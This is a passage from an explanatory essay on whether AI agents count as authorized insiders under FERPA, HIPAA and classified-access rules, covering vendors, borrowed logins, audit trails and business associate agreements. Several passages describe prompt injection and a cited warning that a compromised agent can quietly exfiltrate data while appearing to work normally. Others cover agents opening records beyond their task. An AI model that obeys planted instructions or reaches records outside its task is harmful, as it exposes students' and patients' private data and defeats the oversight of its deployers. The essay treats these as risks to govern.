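# Should AI agents be treated as authorized insiders under access rules?

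## What counts as an insider, and what an AI agent is

Privacy and secrecy laws close certain records to most people but let some people read them because of their jobs. A registrar may read a student's transcript without asking the student, a nurse may read a patient's chart without asking the patient, and an analyst with a clearance may read a classified cable. AI agents have begun to read such records too. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses its own steps and uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. American lawmakers wrote the access rules for people and organisations, and an agent's status under them is unsettled.

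Suppose a university adviser asks an agent why a student cannot register for spring courses. The agent opens the registration record and finds a hold from the bursar. It then opens the billing account, finds that a financial-aid payment fell through, and opens the aid file to learn why. Nobody asked the student's permission, which was not needed if the party that opened those files held a role that qualifies under the law. But it is hard to say which party opened them.

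Universities already use systems close to this one. The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* describes a pilot that began in early 2025, in which coaches for online students work with an agent from the startup Risely AI. The agent draws on the course platform, the student-contact system and enrollment data, flags students with falling grades or enrollment holds, and drafts emails for a coach to review. It can write to only one of the three systems. *From 10 p.m. Questions to Graduation Plans* (Poag and Vega, 2026) presents a campus assistant that explains a hold to the student who has it. The legal question is simpler in that case because the student is asking about their own record, while the adviser is asking about someone else's.

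### Two meanings of "insider"

Lawyers and security staff use "insider" differently. In the legal sense, an authorized insider is a party that an access rule admits because of its role, and the question is whether the party had a right to look. Security staff ask what harm a party could do once inside, and lawful admission doesn't reassure them because it gives the party the access that makes the harm possible.

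The *insider* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three security definitions. One covers any "entity inside the security perimeter" that has authorization and uses it in a way the grantor did not approve. The other two cover "any person with authorized access", whether or not they misuse it. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers persons, including contractors, vendors and repair staff. Software could therefore fall under the "entity" definition, but not under the others if "person" has its ordinary meaning.

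The idea behind the definitions is broader than their wording, though. The Department of Commerce defines insider risk as the risk that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. CISA's examples of accidental insiders include an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. That mistake requires no motive, and an agent with an email tool can make it too. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk of agents to their autonomy, and traditional insider risk to human motivation and limited attention. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that agents combine the hard parts of insider and outsider threats because they receive broad access, as staff do, and can act at a scale more typical of an outside attacker.

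Official guidance has not settled on one answer. CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide treats AI as something that people misuse, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Insiders might poison training data or leak information through unapproved AI systems, and outsiders might deceive employees with deepfakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* also describes new material on AI as a means of manipulation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security centre) wrote with CISA and four other agencies, took a different view earlier that year. The NSA (2026) announced its release in the United States on April 30. The document warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using the agent's legitimate access to take data while the agent appears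 to function normally. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* goes further and counts over-permissioned agents as a danger even when no attacker or human intent is involved.

An AI agent can be an insider risk without being an authorized insider, as the adviser's agent shows. If it works through the adviser's account, it can open every file the adviser can and could mistakenly send those files anywhere the adviser can send mail, so it poses the full risk of an insider. But the university may never have given the agent any legal role, and the law may allow access only to the adviser. Even if the agent is "just a tool" in the legal sense, calling it that does nothing to reduce the risk.

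### How a role-based exception is built

A role-based exception is a rule that lets holders of a stated role see protected records without the subject's consent. It exempts them from a default ban on access or release, but only for a stated purpose. An adviser may open a student's file to advise the student, but may not open a neighbour's out of curiosity. Without that limit, the role would give its holders access to every record. The exception also attaches duties, such as keeping the information from others or accepting penalties for misuse.

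Three federal regimes in the United States follow this pattern:

- The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) requires schools that take certain federal funds to get written consent before they release education records, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions* (2026) explains. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lifts that requirement for school officials with "legitimate educational interests", a role that some outside contractors can also hold.
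- The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bars providers, insurers and their business associates from using or disclosing patient information except as its rules permit or require, in the text that J. J. Keller's *§164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026) reproduces. People inside the organisation get access as workforce members, whose work, in the definition that Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* sets out, is under its "direct control", while outside parties that handle the information on its behalf are business associates.
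- For classified information, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and govinfo publishes, admits a person only with a favorable finding of eligibility (a clearance, in ordinary speech) and a need to know the particular information. Those it admits must receive training, and they face sanctions if they disclose the information knowingly, willfully or negligently.

None of these texts mentions software as a possible holder of a role. The FERPA regulations in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, define a party as "an individual, agency, institution, or organization". The HIPAA definition of a person, in the eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, starts with human beings, includes trusts and corporations, and ends with any "other entity, public or private". An agent is hard to fit under "other entity", because everything earlier in the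 list is a human being or a body that the law already treats as able to hold rights and duties. The executive order doesn't define "person", but it is hard to see what its training requirement would mean for a program. On the plain reading, an agent cannot hold any of these roles itself, so any lawful access it has must come from a role that someone else holds.

### From legal roles to software settings

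Organisations apply these exceptions largely through role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized in 1992. Administrators give each role a set of privileges and assign each user one or more roles, instead of listing permissions person by person. NIST's *Role Based Access Control* reports that by 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more used this method.

The software role and the legal role are easy to confuse. A software role grants privileges, usually without specifying the purposes they may be used for. If the university gives everyone in the role "adviser" the privilege of opening billing accounts, the system will open one whether the adviser is dealing with a registration hold or searching idly. The law forbids the idle search, but the adviser has to refrain from it because the system won't block it.

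Least privilege narrows that gap. NIST's *least privilege* defines it as the principle that a system should restrict users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum access their assigned tasks require. The quoted phrase shows that security specialists were applying the principle to programs well before AI agents arrived. An audit log then helps catch some of the misuse that permissions don't prevent. NIST's *audit log* defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including who or what accessed the system and which operations they performed. Employees who know that a log exists have a reason to stay out of files that are none of their business.

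### What an agent is made of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can interpret a request and produce a next step. The model alone can only produce output, so the developer adds tools, memory and permissions. Tools are connections that let the model do things such as query a registration system or send an email. Memory keeps the results of earlier steps and sometimes of earlier tasks. Permissions determine which records and operations the tools can reach.

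These parts run in a loop. The model receives the adviser's request and proposes an action, such as a search for holds on the student's account. The surrounding software carries out the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes another action based on that result, and the loop continues until the model produces an answer or a limit stops it. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of the task.

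A conventional report on registration holds, by contrast, reads the same fields in the same order each time, and anyone who can read its code can find out which ones. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe this difference using call graphs, which map which parts of a program can invoke which others. The programmer of a conventional system fixes the call graph in the code, whereas an agent assembles its sequence of actions as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with retrieved information. The adviser's agent had no reason to open the aid file until it had read the billing account. Its permissions limited what it could open, but nobody could have told from its code which of the permitted records this request would touch. A trial run would not have shown this reliably either, since agents may act differently on identical prompts, as ASD's ACSC and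 its co-authors note.

Because an agent receives instructions and information mixed together, an outsider can also steer it by placing text in a record or an email that it reads. This attack is known as prompt injection. A conventional report containing the same text would simply print it.

The extent of the difference is debatable. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) was still asking industry how AI agents differ from other software agents. The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks because they consider AI systems fundamentally IT systems, but they also concede that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents. Both points seem right. An agent runs on servers and needs credentials like any other program, but it also decides which files to open,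 a choice organisations used to leave to employees.

### Who gains access, and where the records go

When the agent opens the aid file, at least five candidates could count as the party gaining access:

- The model is the trained program, and one model may serve thousands of customers at once. Zhou and Zhang observe that tasks sharing a model can differ in identity and in what they have permission to do, so admitting "the model" would settle very little.
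- The running agent is the model at work on one task, with its tools, memory and permissions. It fetches the file, but it may exist for only a minute.
- The vendor is the company that supplies the agent. It can sign a contract and answer to a court.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work on its own records and systems, in this case the university. It holds the file already, so on this reading nobody new has gained access at all.
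- The user is the adviser, whose role may cover the file for the purpose of advising this student.

More than one of these can be true, and the technical arrangement affects which are plausible. A vendor-hosted agent runs on an outside company's systems, so records leave the deployer. Arizona's pilot has at least some features of this arrangement. Risely's data layer takes in information from the university's systems, and the university's contracts cover data ownership, access controls and the vendor's obligations. A self-hosted agent runs on systems the deployer controls, and no outside company receives the records.

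Where the agent runs matters legally because the rules depend on whether information is disclosed. HIPAA defines disclosure to include giving access to information "outside the entity holding the information", which covers a hospital's transfer to a vendor but not software running on the hospital's own servers. FERPA's definition covers permitting access to "any party" other than the one that provided or created the record, so whether an agent's access is a disclosure depends largely on whether the agent is a party. Zhou and Zhang draw a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records has permission to read them, but sending them to a hosted service for processing requires a separate decision.

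An agent with a borrowed login works under a human user's account and appears in the logs as that user. Both vendor-hosted and self-hosted agents can work this way. If the adviser's agent uses the adviser's login to open a billing account and an aid file, the audit log will show that the adviser opened them. Someone reviewing the log a month later won't be able to tell from those entries that the adviser saw neither.

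### Three views of the agent

One view treats the agent as a tool of someone who already has access. The school, hospital, vendor or adviser holds the legal role and is responsible for how the agent uses it, and the agent needs no more standing than a search program does. A rival view treats the agent like a new employee in a sensitive post, so someone should vet it before it sees anything, decide what it needs to know, and keep watching it afterwards, as governments do with people who hold clearances. Many security specialists prefer to give each agent its own identity and very little trust. The agent then never acts under a person's name, its permissions are narrow, and the system checks each request instead of relying on the agent to behave well.

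Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether someone can specify in advance which records an agent will need. The tool view is easiest to defend if they can, because the purpose limit then works much as it does for a human employee. If the need becomes clear only as the agent reads, the adviser's one-line request authorizes either too little to finish the job or far more than the job turns out to require.

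The views also differ on whether agents misuse their access, through error, prompt injection or pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended. Vetting makes sense if tests before deployment predict how an agent behaves afterwards. If they do not, the case for narrow permissions and constant checks is stronger, and letting an agent use a person's account starts to look reckless.

It is also unclear whether audit and sanctions work on software. An employee who snoops knows they can lose a job or a clearance. An agent has neither, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company, who may not have known which files the agent opened.

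## The view that the vendor holds the role: AI agents and student records

The tool view holds that an AI agent needs no role of its own under an access rule, because roles belong to people and organisations. Universities have long used software to read student records, for instance to check degree requirements or list unpaid bills. Only the people who ran that software needed a right to see the records. On this view, when an agent opens a student's billing account for an adviser, the adviser or the university has opened it. If an outside company runs the agent, that company has gained access too.

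The best argument for the view is that a role under FERPA comes with duties, and whoever holds it has to be able to carry them out and answer for a breach. A university can discipline an adviser or end a vendor's contract. If the agent itself counted as the school official, the university and the vendor could both blame a role-holder with no job, money or legal standing to lose.

The view also fits how the government has handled earlier software. The U.S. Department of Education added contractors to the school-official rule in a 2008 notice, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy*. One commenter asked how the rule would apply to universities that outsource email to companies such as Microsoft or Google. The Department replied that schools should make clear in their contracts that the outside party may use the records only on the school's terms. It did not treat the mail software as a separate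 recipient. The Department justified including contractors on the ground that FERPA already covers records kept by "a person acting for" a school. In health care, HIPAA gives business associates their role on a similar basis.

A vendor named as the role-holder must still meet FERPA's conditions to qualify. How many of those conditions apply depends on where the agent runs and whose account it uses.

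### Whether machine reading is a disclosure

FERPA requires consent only when a school discloses information that identifies a student. Under the regulations on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page, the student must then sign a consent that specifies the records, the purpose and the recipients, unless an exception applies. Disclosure requires a party to receive the information, and FERPA's definition of a party lists only people and organisations. A university that hosts its own agent can therefore argue that it discloses nothing when the agent reads a record, because no outside company receives the record and a program is not a party.

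FERPA treats sharing a student record within the university as a disclosure. Its list of disclosures that need no consent begins with those to "other school officials, including teachers", so even showing a file to a colleague counts. The law allows this without consent if the colleague has a legitimate educational interest. Keeping the record inside the university would help under HIPAA, but under FERPA the argument for self-hosted agents has to rest on the agent not being a party.

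It seems sound on that ground. In 2008, the U.S. Department of Education reasoned similarly about student ID cards. It said that printing an ID number on a card is not a disclosure "without more", but that a school that has not designated the number as public directory information needs consent or an exception before it discloses the card to anyone. Loading an aid file into a server's memory is like printing the card, because the agent has put the information in a new place but no person or organisation has received it.

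The agent's reading of the file is not itself a disclosure, but most tasks also involve telling someone what it says. Suppose an adviser asks why a student can't register, and the agent reports that an aid payment fell through because of a dispute over the family's income. The university has now disclosed that dispute to the adviser, who probably needs to know that the payment failed but may have no legitimate interest in the reason. The same test of legitimate interest applies if the agent emails a colleague, or if a vendor's engineer logs in to repair a self-hosted agent and can see the files it has read.

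An awkward consequence of this view is that a self-hosted agent could read every aid and disciplinary file on campus to rank students by their risk of dropping out, and the consent rule would not apply until a person saw the ranking. Even then, that person would receive only names and scores, not the underlying files. FERPA's text seems to allow this because its consent rule restricts releasing records but not analyzing them. This may justify changing the law, but it is a weak reason to read "party" as including software.

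FERPA counts information recorded in any form, including on computer media, as a record, so an agent's own notes can qualify. If an agent notes that a named student did not receive expected financial aid, and the university or its vendor keeps the note, it is probably an education record. The student could then ask to inspect it, and the university would have to allow this within 45 days. The student could also ask for a correction if the note was wrong.

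### How a vendor qualifies as a school official

A university that uses a vendor-hosted agent is clearly disclosing student records, because the company that receives them is an organisation. The university must therefore qualify the company under the school-official exception, which covers outside parties if three conditions are met.

The company has to perform a service for which the university would otherwise use employees, such as advising students. The U.S. Department of Education explained that this condition stops the exception from covering every vendor that wants records in order to offer a product. For example, a school cannot use the exception to give student ID numbers to an insurer that hopes to sell students discounted car insurance. But the school does not need to have staff who could do the work. A district that has never employed a lawyer may still share records with outside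 counsel. A university could therefore give a vendor's agent a job too large for its own advisers, such as checking every student for holds each night.

The university must also directly control how the company uses and maintains the records, which is the hardest condition to apply to an agent.

Finally, the company must use the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and must not pass them on except as FERPA and the university allow. In 2008, one commenter worried that contractors serving many schools might use all their records for something unrelated. The Department answered that the limit on use already forbids this and applies to both employees and contractors. With agents, the obvious worry is training, because a vendor that trains a general product on one university's identifiable aid files is using them for something other than advising that university's students.

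Many agent vendors use a model run by another company, which then also receives the records. Commenters asked in 2008 about subcontractors and "third- or fourth-party database hosting companies". The Department gave only the general rule that a contractor may redisclose records solely as the school directs. A university that has approved the agent's vendor therefore still needs to know who runs the model.

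A vendor that meets all three conditions may hold the role, but the role does not entitle it to see every record. The university must also determine that the vendor has a legitimate educational interest in the records it receives. According to the U.S. Department of Education, a school violates FERPA if it gives someone access solely because they are a school official. Under the current regulations in the eCFR, the university sets the criteria for a legitimate educational interest and must publish them in an annual notice.

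It must also use reasonable methods to ensure that officials access only the records in which they have such an interest. It can choose among physical, technological and administrative controls, but if it relies on a written policy alone, it must make sure the policy works.

Under this duty, the breadth of the vendor's login matters, perhaps more than anything the agent does with it. Disclosure includes permitting access, so a university that gives a vendor a standing login to the whole billing system has arguably disclosed every account in it on the first day, including accounts the agent never opens. A parent complained in 2008 about district software that let every school official read the education plans of every special-education student. The Department replied that FERPA forbids officials from having such access without a legitimate interest, and that the example showed the need for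 adequate controls. A vendor with a login to everything is in much the same position as those officials. It is harder to say how narrowly a university could limit the login for an agent, because the agent finds out what it needs as it reads.

### Direct control and the agent's choice of steps

The direct-control condition predates agents, and it's not obvious what it requires of them. The U.S. Department of Education explained that the condition is meant to ensure that a school shares records with a provider only if the school can control the provider's "maintenance, use, and redisclosure" of them. Its example was a school that requires a contractor to keep records in a particular way and to produce them when parents ask.

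On a narrow reading, direct control is about data handling. The university controls where the vendor stores the records, who may see them, what they are used for and when the vendor deletes them. Which file the agent opens next is part of how the vendor does its job, much as an outside lawyer decides which documents to read. The 2008 notice gives this reading some support. Commenters asked whether a school must monitor a contractor's operations, and the reply imposed no such duty. The reply also said that direct control does not change a contractor's status as an independent contractor.

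On a broader reading of "use", opening a student's aid file to explain a registration hold counts as using it. The notice forbids contractors to use records "except as directed" by the school, so if an agent opens the file on its own initiative, someone has to explain how the school directed it to do so.

The broader reading fits the text better, but it need not require the university to approve each step. Schools routinely direct human contractors in general terms, by telling them what the work is and what is off limits, and a university can do the same with an agent. It is harder to know whether the agent will follow the instruction. A lawyer who is told to read only what the case requires understands the limit and can lose their licence for ignoring it. A vendor can promise that its agent will open only relevant files, but it cannot confirm this from the code, because the agent chooses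 its steps as it runs.

A university would have a much stronger claim to direct control if it set the agent's permissions itself and could switch the agent off. Its claim would be weak if the vendor could add tools or replace the model without asking, since either change could alter which records the agent opens. The regulation doesn't make this distinction, but control over use would seem to mean little without it.

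The condition is also less demanding on paper than it sounds. In 2008, one commenter proposed a standard from banking law that would require schools to take reasonable steps to choose capable contractors and to bind them by contract to protect the records. The Department called this unworkable, partly because schools would then need formal contracts even with parent volunteers. It recommended written agreements but did not require them. It also noted that FERPA does not specifically require schools to verify that a contractor has the resources to safeguard records, and that the Department had no authority to require background checks. A university could therefore give an agent's vendor access to records without investigating the company or the agent, as long as the university could control what happened to the records.

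### Agents that borrow an adviser's login

The tool view seems simplest when the agent uses an adviser's login, because the adviser already has the role and the agent only types on the adviser's behalf. This is nearly accurate if the agent is self-hosted. Only the adviser receives any information, and the question under FERPA is whether the adviser had a legitimate interest in what the agent reported.

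An adviser's role entitles them to read student records but not to pass the records to an outside company of their own choosing. An adviser who signs up for a commercial browser agent and lets it work in the student-records system does exactly that, because each page the agent reads goes to the company that hosts it. The university never decided that this company was a school official, has no control over what it does with the pages, and may not know that it exists. A single lapse may not put the university in breach, because the U.S. Department of Education describes a university's responsibility as avoiding a "policy or practice" of improper release. A university that knew many advisers worked this way and did nothing would be harder to defend.

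Borrowed logins also fit poorly with the regulations on the U.S. Department of Education page, which require schools to use reasonable methods to identify and authenticate the school officials and other parties that receive records. The Department warned in 2008 that a password alone might not be enough for some kinds of information. Even a second check, such as a code sent to the adviser's phone, shows only that the adviser was present at sign-in. An agent might go on opening files for an hour afterwards, and the system would attribute all of it to the adviser.

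### What universities and the Department have said

Universities have responded to some of these problems by approving tools one at a time. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *FERPA and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* prohibits staff from sharing FERPA-protected data with a generative AI tool unless the tool has undergone appropriate review. As of April 2026, the approved meeting summarizers were the ones built into Zoom and Webex. Approval means the university has found that the tools are secure and that the vendor does not receive meeting data for its own purposes. Those findings correspond roughly to FERPA's conditions on control and reuse. Unit heads then decide whether their staff may use the tools, and in which meetings.

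The registrar applies the tool view to the summaries. FERPA excludes from education records any notes that stay in the sole possession of their maker and serve only as a memory aid. The University of Wisconsin–Madison applies this exclusion to an AI-written summary that only one person has viewed, which makes sense only if the person, not the software, counts as the maker. Once the host shares the summary or uploads it to an advising system, it becomes an education record. A human must review and correct it first.

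This kind of approval is less informative about agents, which the page doesn't mention. A meeting summarizer receives what people say in one meeting, so the university knows roughly what it will process. An agent with access to student systems chooses among records, and approving its vendor doesn't settle which ones it may open. The Madison registrar's page says only that employees must follow FERPA whatever tool they use. It contains no rule on AI and legitimate educational interest that would bear on this question, although vendor blogs credit the registrar with one. The University of Arizona's pilot comes closer to limiting the agent itself, because it restricts write access and has a coach review each email.

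The Department of Education does not appear to have issued any guidance on agents under FERPA. Its Student Privacy Policy Office's *SPPO Guidance List*, last updated in June 2025, includes general guides for parents and students but nothing on AI. In a January 2026 memo to the Department, *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, Langevine (2026) asked for binding rules on how universities use student data in AI systems. In August the Department sent schools a letter about the educational value of technology, according to THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026).

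The Department has since withdrawn more guidance than it has added. It rescinded 118 documents on December 3, 2026, according to *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026). *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of them addressed AI bias in schools. Knott mentions no student-privacy documents among the 118, and the FERPA regulations remain in force when guidance is withdrawn. Universities therefore have to apply a 2008 rule to agents largely on their own.

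### Whether the exception already admits too much

Critics of the school-official exception think it was too loose even before agents arrived. Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, argues that a school can make a commercial AI platform a "school official" with a contract clause, after which the platform handles student data with little oversight. Clarke is writing about learning platforms, which record details such as how long a child hesitates before answering. According to Clarke, a typical school district relies on thousands of educational applications and adopted most of them without a formal privacy review. A school could give an agent access in the same way, and the agent could reach more sensitive material because it reads the school's existing files as well as the data generated by its own use.

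A few commenters made this complaint during the 2008 rulemaking, telling the Department that admitting contractors went against the statute's plain language and Congress's intent. The Department answered that the change stayed within a plain reading of the statute, because FERPA's definition of education records already includes records kept by someone acting for a school. It also declined to list the kinds of outside parties that could qualify and left that decision to schools.

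Some of Clarke's criticism overstates what the regulations allow. A contract clause alone is not enough, since the vendor must actually be under the school's control. Clarke also cites a 2022 Danish case in which regulators stopped a municipality from using Google's classroom tools because its contract did not prevent Google from processing student data for its own commercial purposes. In the United States, the limit on reuse forbids the same conduct, at least while the data identifies students, although Clarke writes that the school-official exception permits it.

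The argument about de-identified data has a similar flaw. Clarke describes a rule under which vendors remove a set of direct identifiers and may then use the data relatively freely. The regulation on the U.S. Department of Education page requires more, including a reasonable determination that nobody could identify the student by combining the data with other reasonably available information. Clarke is more convincing in noting that researchers have repeatedly re-identified supposedly anonymous educational data. A vendor might therefore mistakenly believe that it had met the standard.

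The criticism is strongest on enforcement. Clarke reports that FERPA requires no review before a school deploys a system and that, as of 2025, the Education Department had never fined an institution for a violation. Students cannot sue under the act, so enforcement falls mainly to the Student Privacy Policy Office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*. The Justice Department now reviews and investigates complaints under an agreement that leaves final decisions with the Education Department, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Student Privacy Protection Partnership*. The conditions on vendors are fairly strict as written, but a vendor that ignores them has little reason to expect a penalty under FERPA.

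Students and parents also have little say. A consent form would list which records the university was releasing, to whom and why. Under the school-official exception, the university instead gives an annual notice of general criteria, which need not name a vendor or mention an agent. Students have no right to opt out, and schools need not record disclosures to school officials.

Students can still ask to see their records, but that right is less useful when a company holds them. Venzke (2025), in *Statement of Cody Venzke*, testified to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union that parents who ask for data held by education technology companies get "the runaround". The same could happen to a student who asks what a vendor's agent has stored about them. Venzke's objection is narrower than Clarke's. He describes FERPA's exceptions as narrow and argues that their limits already apply to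 educational AI, so student data must stay under schools' control and serve only its original purpose. He wants schools and the Department to uphold those limits, and states to remain free to add their own.

Defenders of the exception reply that asking for consent each time is impractical, and agents make that reply stronger. Consent has to specify the records, but in the adviser's case nobody knew that the aid file mattered until the agent had read the billing account. Either the agent would have to stop for a signature at each new file, which would make it useless for routine advising, or the student would have to sign a form covering nearly everything, which would protect the student very little. Even Venzke accepts that telling families about every part of a student's record would be unworkable and would overwhelm them.

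The second part of the reply is that contracts can protect students in ways that consent can't. A university can forbid a vendor to train on its records, require it to delete them after each task, and insist on approving any company that supplies the model. It has lawyers and some bargaining power, which a student facing a consent form lacks. But a contract protects students only if the university negotiates it well and enforces it. A university that depends on an agent may be reluctant to accuse its vendor of a breach, and students can't sue either the university or the vendor under FERPA.

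Clarke wants Congress to place vendors under the same obligations as schools, ban them from training commercial models on student data, and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce both rules. The proposed model is the Commission's 2023 case against the education company Edmodo, which ended with an order to delete algorithms trained on unlawfully collected data. But that case rested on a law protecting children under thirteen, which would not protect a university student with a registration hold. Direct obligations would fill a gap, because the vendor would answer to a regulator even when the university preferred not to complain.

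Universities could act sooner, because FERPA lets them give students more rights than it requires. A university could name its agents in the annual notice, list the systems they can open, and let students ask for a human adviser to handle their case without an agent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison already does something similar for meetings, advising hosts to tell everyone present that an AI summarizer is running and to consider turning it off if a participant objects.

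## The view that the vendor or hospital holds the role: AI agents and health records

HIPAA supports the tool view more firmly than FERPA does. It requires a hospital to have a contract with an outside company that handles patient information on its behalf, and it lets the government fine that company directly, which is close to what Clarke wants Congress to do for student records. HIPAA also limits how an organisation uses records internally, as well as how it discloses them. If a hospital had a self-hosted agent read every chart to rank its patients, that would count as a "use", because the definition in the eCFR covers examining or analyzing information within the organisation. A university can do the same with its students' aid files without triggering FERPA's consent rule.

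### Workforce members and business associates

HIPAA binds "covered entities", which are insurers, providers who deal with insurers electronically, and clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. Those who work for a covered entity see its records as either workforce members or business associates. Workforce members are employees, volunteers, trainees and others whose work the entity directly controls, whether or not it pays them. A business associate is a person outside the workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on the entity's behalf, for work such as billing, data analysis or reviewing whether a treatment is necessary.

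An agent fits the control part of the workforce definition better than most employees do, because a hospital can limit its tools, record its steps and stop it mid-task. But the definition covers only persons, and a program could count as a person under HIPAA only as an "other entity". HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs electronic records, makes that reading even harder to defend. It requires hospitals to limit access to "persons or software programs" with the proper access rights, and the words "or software programs" would add nothing if a program were already a person.

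An agent cannot be a business associate either, because a business associate must also be a person. The company that supplies the agent is a corporation, which counts as a person, and it becomes a business associate by doing the work, even if no one has signed a contract. A hospital that lets an agent company process charts without a contract is therefore breaking the rule.

A hospital that runs the agent on its own servers may have no business associate. If the vendor only sold the software and never receives patient information, it does nothing that the definition lists. The agent's reading is then the hospital's own use of the records, and the hospital alone is responsible for it. This changes if the vendor's engineers can see charts when they log in to repair the agent.

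### What the agreement must contain

The Department of Education recommends written agreements with school contractors but does not require them. HIPAA requires one, called a business associate agreement, and prescribes most of its contents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.504 Uses and disclosures* (2018), the agreement must:

- set out how the company may use and disclose the information, and allow almost nothing that would be unlawful if the hospital did it
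- require safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule for electronic records
- require the company to report any use or disclosure outside the contract that it becomes aware of
- hold subcontractors to the same restrictions
- make records available so that patients can inspect them, have them amended and get an account of certain disclosures
- open the company's practices and books on patient information to the federal health department
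- require the company to return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible
- let the hospital end the contract if the company violates a material term.

Some of these terms work less well for agents than for a billing firm. For example, a company must report that its agent opened a chart without a reason, but only once it becomes aware of this, so a company that never checks which charts its agent opened will have little to report.

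The duty to return or destroy information covers anything the company still maintains "in any form", so it applies to an agent's memory, its notes and any logs that contain patient details. A model trained on the charts is harder to deal with, because the company might say it can't remove one hospital's patients from it. In that case the contract must limit further uses to the purposes that make destruction infeasible, and it is difficult to see how selling the model to other hospitals could be one of them.

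It is not entirely clear whether the company may train on the charts. The contract may let a business associate use patient information for its own "proper management and administration", and a vendor could argue that improving its product counts. That seems a stretch, because the phrase more naturally describes running the business than building what it sells. The regulation permits contracts to allow such uses but does not require them to, so a hospital can settle the matter by ruling out training in its contract.

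A hospital must obtain promises from the company about how it will handle information. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious violations, it must get the company to fix them or, if that fails, end the contract where feasible. None of the required terms concerns the quality of the agent, and the contract rules don't require anyone to test beforehand whether the agent stays within its task.

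### Model providers and other subcontractors

An agent company often rents its servers from one firm and its model from another, and both may receive patient information without dealing with the hospital. HIPAA defines a subcontractor as a person to whom a business associate delegates a function, activity or service, and it makes a subcontractor that handles patient information a business associate too. The federal health department added this in 2013 so that protections would not lapse when a company passed the work to someone else. Bricker Graydon reproduces the rule with the department's commentary.

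The hospital has an agreement with the agent company, the agent company has one with the model provider, and the model provider needs one with any firm to which it passes the records. According to the 2013 rulemaking commentary reproduced by Bricker Graydon, the business associate must obtain assurances about its subcontractors, and the hospital doesn't have to. The hospital may therefore never see the agent company's contract with the model provider unless it insists.

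HHS, the federal health department, concluded that a cloud company storing encrypted patient information for a hospital is a business associate even if it has no key to decrypt the information, because it still receives and maintains it. A model provider might argue that it isn't receiving records, because none of its employees look at them and its systems delete each request after answering it, but HHS rejected a similar argument from cloud companies. The guidance dates from October 7, 2016, according to Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), and it covers companies that process data as well as those that store it.

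The case against the model provider is stronger than the one against that cloud company. A model generally needs readable text, so encryption can't keep the content from the provider's systems in the same way. Deleting the text quickly doesn't help the provider either, because creating or receiving patient information is enough, even if the company doesn't keep it.

HHS also explained how the parties can divide their duties. If only the hospital decides who can view the data, the hospital may handle user identification while the cloud company handles encryption. The cloud company must still control access to its own administrative tools, because an intruder who reached them could affect every customer. HHS wants the parties to put the division in writing, and it does not hold the cloud company responsible for failures that are solely the customer's. Similarly, a hospital could decide which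 staff may give an agent tasks, while the agent company secures the systems the agent runs on.

Under the cloud guidance, a company can be a business associate even if it can't read the information it holds. This is a problem for the view that the role should belong to whatever does the reading. HIPAA assigns the role to the person or company that has custody of the information and can be held to a contract, and an agent's ability to understand a chart doesn't change who that is.

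### Access rights for software

The Security Rule, by contrast, requires a hospital or business associate to allow access to electronic patient information "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights" (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). HHS adopted this section in 2003, long before language models had access to charts. It plainly covers software such as a program that collects the day's charges for billing. Such a program needs permission to read certain fields, but nobody would call it a member of the workforce.

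Under HIPAA, software can have access rights without holding a role, which stays with the hospital or the vendor. KFMC's *Technical Safeguards* notes that procedures for granting access must be consistent with the Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA that limits uses and disclosures of health information, so a hospital can't make a use lawful just by giving a program permission to carry it out.

Under the tool view, a hospital can still give an agent its own account and narrow permissions, rather than have it work under somebody else's, while remaining fully responsible for what it does. This gives people who want agents to have separate identities much of what they want without changing who holds the role.

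The rule is less clear on whether a hospital must give an agent its own account. It requires a unique name or number for tracking each user's identity, and procedures to verify that "a person or entity" seeking access is the one claimed. Neither requirement mentions software, although the access standard in the same section does. The better reading is that a hospital that has granted rights to a program should be able to tell its activity from a person's, though a hospital could argue that the nurse is the user when an agent works through a nurse's account. A unique identifier is meant to show who did what, and it can't do that if the nurse made only ten of the two hundred chart openings recorded under the nurse's name.

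A nurse who lets a consumer AI agent work in the chart system creates the same problem as the adviser with a commercial browser agent, because the records go to an outside company that the hospital never approved. That company also lacks the business associate agreement that HIPAA requires.

### The minimum necessary rule

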